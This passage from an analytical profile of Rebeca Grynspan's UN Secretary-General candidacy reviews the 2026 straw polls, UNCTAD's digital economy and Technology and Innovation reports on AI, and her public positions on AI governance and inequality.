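Human rights groups have also criticised Grynspan for not speaking up when Costa Rica refused entry to Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent investigator on human rights in the Palestinian territories, who was due to receive an honorary degree there. Defending Albanese would have meant criticising the government that had nominated Grynspan, and would have risked offending the United States, which has imposed sanctions on Albanese. These are understandable reasons for a candidate to stay quiet, but the criticism is relevant to the job because a UN Secretary-General would often have to defend UN experts against member states. The AsiaOne article includes no reply from Grynspan on either issue.

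After the ninth poll, the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, called for candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*). María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador withdrew on 1 December, the day after the tenth poll. Waltz now says the Council may need "contingency plans" if it cannot agree before Guterres leaves on 31 December. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, told the Associated Press that most diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, though the deadlock could still bring in new candidates (ABC News).

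Liberia took over the Council's presidency on 1 December. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, promised to consult all 15 members but gave no date for an eleventh poll, according to allAfrica (2026).

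## How AI and digital policy entered UNCTAD's agenda

UNCTAD had been publishing on the digital economy for two decades when Grynspan arrived. Its regular series of reports on electronic commerce began in 2000 and became the Information Economy Report in 2005 and the Digital Economy Report in 2019. The early editions covered practical matters such as internet access, online payments and the legal recognition of electronic contracts. By 2019 the main subject was data. UNCTAD's economists argued that people in developing countries were supplying raw data to a few foreign platforms and then paying for the services those platforms built with it. By their count, American and Chinese companies accounted for 90 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms.

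The Technology and Innovation Report, a separate series, had also addressed AI before she took office. Its February 2021 edition covered 11 "frontier technologies", including AI, gene editing and solar power, and ranked 158 countries by how ready they were to use these technologies.

UNCTAD released the Digital Economy Report 2021 on 29 September 2021, about two weeks into Grynspan's term, so the staff had written it before she arrived. It already contained much of what UNCTAD would later argue about AI. According to the report, the United States and China had attracted 94 percent of the money invested in AI start-ups over the previous five years and employed 70 percent of the top AI researchers.

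Under Grynspan, UNCTAD went from covering AI as one topic among several to treating it as a subject of its own. The 2023 Technology and Innovation Report was about green technology, and the Digital Economy Report 2024 covered the environmental impact of computing, including the electricity used by data centres and the minerals used in devices. UNCTAD did not devote an edition of either series to AI until April 2025. By then ChatGPT had been out for more than two years and most international organisations were writing about AI, so the choice of topic is weak evidence of her own priorities.

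### UNCTAD's place in the UN talks

UNCTAD has a more direct role in negotiations on data. It provides the secretariat of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where governments discuss technology policy. In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, and asked the Commission to set up a working group on data governance. Half the group's members represent governments, and half come from business, research, civil society and technical bodies. The group was due to report by the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

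Data rules matter for AI because developers train models on data, and a country that cannot control or pool its own data has less to build with. UNCTAD's staff can influence talks on these rules through the papers they write and the experts they invite, but do not vote. In April 2026 Grynspan told the General Assembly that she had been very involved in the Pact for the Future. She singled out the part on reforming international finance, according to the United Nations transcript.

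The UNCTAD conference of October 2025 gave the organisation no power over AI. Governments could use the Geneva Consensus to ask for research, meetings and technical help, but not to impose duties on companies or each other.

Agencies other than UNCTAD support the UN's main talks on AI. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 for governments and others to compare experience and discuss cooperation, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Inter Press Service reported. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, coordinate its secretariat and work with the office of the UN's technology envoy, according to the opening speeches in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Even eTrade for all,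 a partnership on online trade that UNCTAD leads, names ITU as the coordinator of the preparations.

Grynspan's last working day at UNCTAD before going on leave was 27 February 2026, according to Arab News' *Costa Rica's Grynspan pledges reform in bid for UN chief job* (2026), so UNCTAD's later publications on AI are not part of her record.

### The Technology and Innovation Report 2025

The report issued under Grynspan's leadership is best known for four numbers, which UNCTAD put at or near the top of its press release, *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025). Each number measures something narrower than it seems to.

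The $4.8 trillion is a forecast of the AI market in 2033, up from $189 billion in 2023. To reach it, sales of AI products and services would have to grow by about 38 percent a year. UNCTAD took the forecast from outside sources, which its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) lists under the chart as "various online market research reports". The firms that sell such reports disagree widely about what counts as AI. The press release compares the sum to the German economy, but the comparison conveys only scale, because GDP excludes the cost of inputs and sales revenue includes it.

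The second number is 40 percent, the share of the world's business-funded research and development that 100 companies carried out in 2022. It covers all research, including work on new drugs and cars, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. American companies accounted for about half of the spending by these 100. The Chinese share rose from 2 to 13 percent in a decade, and no other developing country had a company in the group.

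Third, AI could affect 40 percent of the world's jobs. UNCTAD took the underlying estimates from earlier studies, which ask how far AI could do or assist with the tasks in each occupation. A job is open to automation if AI could replace much of the work, and to augmentation if AI is more likely to help the person doing it. The shares differ greatly by income:

| Country group | Jobs open to automation | Jobs open to augmentation |
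|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 33% | 27% |
| Emerging economies | 24% | 16% |
| Low-income economies | 18% | 8% |

These figures are not forecasts of unemployment. Rich countries have more jobs at risk because they have more office work, though poor countries are usually seen as the main victims. Poor countries have fewer jobs directly at risk, but also fewer in which AI could make workers more productive.

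The last number is the 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that the press release describes as absent from major AI governance discussions. The release does not explain the count, but the same number appears in the September 2024 report of an AI advisory body that Guterres had set up. That body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. It found that 118 countries had joined none of the initiatives and that seven had joined all of them.

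By this count, a country could be "absent" even if it took part in every UN negotiation on AI. UNESCO's member states, for instance, had all adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The number is still a fair measure of how many countries were missing when the richer countries drew up their own principles, but it is now dated, because every UN member could attend the Global Dialogue in 2026.

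UNCTAD's policy scheme has three "leverage points": infrastructure, data and skills. Infrastructure means electricity, internet access and the computing power to train and run models. Data must be good and varied enough for a model to work for the people it is meant for. Skills range from basic data literacy to writing algorithms. The scheme's main claim is that the three depend on one another. A government will get little for its money if it buys servers without training anyone to use them, and skilled people tend to leave a country that has no servers.

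UNCTAD mostly advises poorer countries to adapt AI to what they have by designing tools for weak internet connections, combining new sources of data, keeping interfaces simple and finding partners for what they lack. Its examples include portable X-ray machines with AI support and a Chinese project to predict crop yields. Internationally, it proposes a shared computing facility, though the report did not commit anyone to pay for it. It also proposes more open data and open-source software, training between developing countries, and public disclosure by AI companies, similar to environmental and social reporting.

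### Does concentration lead to wider inequality?

UNCTAD bases its case on two separate mechanisms. First, a few companies own the computing power and do the research, and their lead brings in money for more of both, so countries trying to enter the industry fall further behind. Second, AI takes capital to build and may save labour, so its owners gain at the expense of wage earners. Countries that attracted factories and call centres with low wages could lose that advantage even if they never buy an AI system, because their foreign customers can automate the work at home.

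The evidence that the industry is concentrated is good, although one of UNCTAD's measures is poor. UNCTAD notes that the United States has about a third of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance, but owners enter that ranking voluntarily, and many of the largest AI clusters are not in it. More recently, Guterres told the Global Dialogue that a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. According to the United Nations, he put private investment in AI infrastructure in the previous year at nearly half a trillion dollars and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity a rounding error by comparison.

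It is harder to show that concentrated ownership keeps other countries from using AI. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, shortly before UNCTAD's report, and open-weight models have since trailed the best closed ones by only months. A hospital or ministry in a poor country can now build on a capable model without training its own, and competition from free models limits what the leading companies can charge. AI has also spread unusually quickly. Guterres said it had reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took 15.

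Countries still need computing power to use open-weight models. Large models require expensive chips and reliable electricity, and a country without them has to rent both, usually from abroad. Most of the strong open-weight models also come from China or the United States, whose companies decide whether to release future ones. The first mechanism therefore seems weaker than UNCTAD described for access to models, but about as strong for infrastructure.

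The second mechanism does not depend on access, and cheap open models could speed it up. The evidence on it is mixed. UNCTAD acknowledges that most research on productivity gains covers early adopters in rich countries. In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said that AI's net effect on jobs was positive but that many of the new service jobs paid poorly. As Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, she described young people serving coffee who would once have gone into routine professional work. Her remarks fit UNCTAD's concern about inequality within countries but do not settle whether the gap between countries will grow.

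### Grynspan's own position

Grynspan's foreword to the report is the best summary of her position while she ran UNCTAD. She wrote that technological progress drives growth but does not by itself ensure that income is shared fairly or that people's lives improve. She wanted countries to jointly write a global AI framework aimed at shared prosperity and public goods. This resembles her remark in Costa Rica that economic and social development are two faces of the same coin.

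She put it more bluntly in an interview at a 2025 AI summit in Abu Dhabi. "There is no way that trickle down will make the trick," she said, and called for "inclusion by design", according to GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design*. She stressed financing as the remedy and wanted the World Bank and the IMF to take more risk so that private investors would put more into developing countries, many of which spend more on debt service than on health or education. That is a plausible way to pay for power stations and data centres, but it would do less about market power. The interview was part of a series made in partnership with Microsoft, one of the companies UNCTAD had used to illustrate market dominance.

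As a candidate she has been more enthusiastic. In her vision statement, *A New Vision for the United Nations* (May 2026), she wrote that the UN should work with those at the leading edge of the technology and "accelerate its diffusion" so that digital divides do not grow. She asked whether abundance would be humanity's common inheritance or "its deepest divide". She sees the UN's task as making sure that everyone benefits from the future, not trying "to control the future" or "to slow it down".

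This is in tension with the foreword, where she had written that new technologies were often spreading faster than governments could respond. Both can be true if AI is spreading too fast for regulators in some places and too slowly for users in others, as UNCTAD's figures roughly suggest. The effect on poor countries then depends heavily on what they get. Computing power, skills and models they can adapt would make them less dependent, whereas subscriptions to foreign services alone would let more people use AI but leave the revenue and control abroad. UNCTAD had warned that the leading companies' commercial motives do not always match the public interest, but the vision statement has no such warning. She may have left it out because she needs the United States and China not to veto her candidacy, though this is only a guess.

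The Center for Policy Dialogue, a think tank in Bangladesh, and Southern Voice, a network of research institutes in developing countries, criticise Grynspan as vague on AI in their part of the 1 for 8 Billion profile. They write that she acknowledges its growing importance but has not addressed how it may shape development. They add that she has named three priorities for AI governance, but list only one, "bridging the global digital divide".

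The criticism fairly describes her campaign, but not her whole record. Her vision statement mentions that AI is changing the nature of work, but not which workers in poor countries could lose their jobs, what might happen to exports based on cheap labour or who should pay for computing power. The report she introduced in 2025 covers jobs and exports at length and makes a proposal on paying for computing power. UNCTAD's staff did that analysis, and she has used little of it in her campaign.

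She has been more specific about how the UN should use AI. She wants it in everyday operations and in early-warning systems, to identify risks before they turn into violence. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, mentions using AI to anticipate crises in its one-sentence summary of her platform.

Explaining in 2025 how UNCTAD had coped with losing a fifth of its posts, Grynspan said, "We are using much more data science and AI in some of our work." Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* treats this as an advantage over her rivals. Its author, Jérôme Crettol, runs a company that develops AI tools for diplomacy, and he gives no figures for what UNCTAD's systems do or how much work they save. Her remark shows that UNCTAD uses AI, but not that AI made up for the lost staff.

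AI has hardly come up in her public hearings. At the General Assembly in April 2026, she raised it only in her opening statement, saying that an algorithm created in one country "reshapes lives in every other". Nobody asked her about it in three hours. At the candidates' town hall on 23 July, the moderators asked how a UN Secretary-General should deal with powerful private companies. Grynspan answered by talking about AI and "polylateralism", by which she meant including companies, scientists and civil society in the discussion alongside governments, according to the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*. She praised the UN's new scientific panel on AI and said the UN could use the technology more, for example to protect women in crisis areas. She did not say what she would do if a company refused to cooperate.

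Grynspan does not appear to have spoken publicly about humans losing control of advanced AI, or about how to test and contain the most capable models. Neither subject comes up in her foreword, her vision statement, her April hearing or her town hall answers. The closest reference is in the vision statement, which lists autonomous systems among the technologies creating security risks that existing frameworks were not built to handle. The "human-in-command" principle she endorsed in 2019 as a member of the Global Commission on the Future of Work was about decisions affecting employees. At the town hall, the question on autonomous weapons went to Grossi. When the moderators asked all the candidates for the greatest threat facing the world's people, Grynspan named the belief that "might is right".

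Her silence is noticeable because others in similar positions have addressed the subject. In his July speech, Guterres called for common safety standards for the most advanced systems and a ban on weapons that kill without human control. In October, Georgieva, whose institution also deals mainly with economics, compared AI to a racing car that needs barriers to keep it from killing people if it leaves the track.
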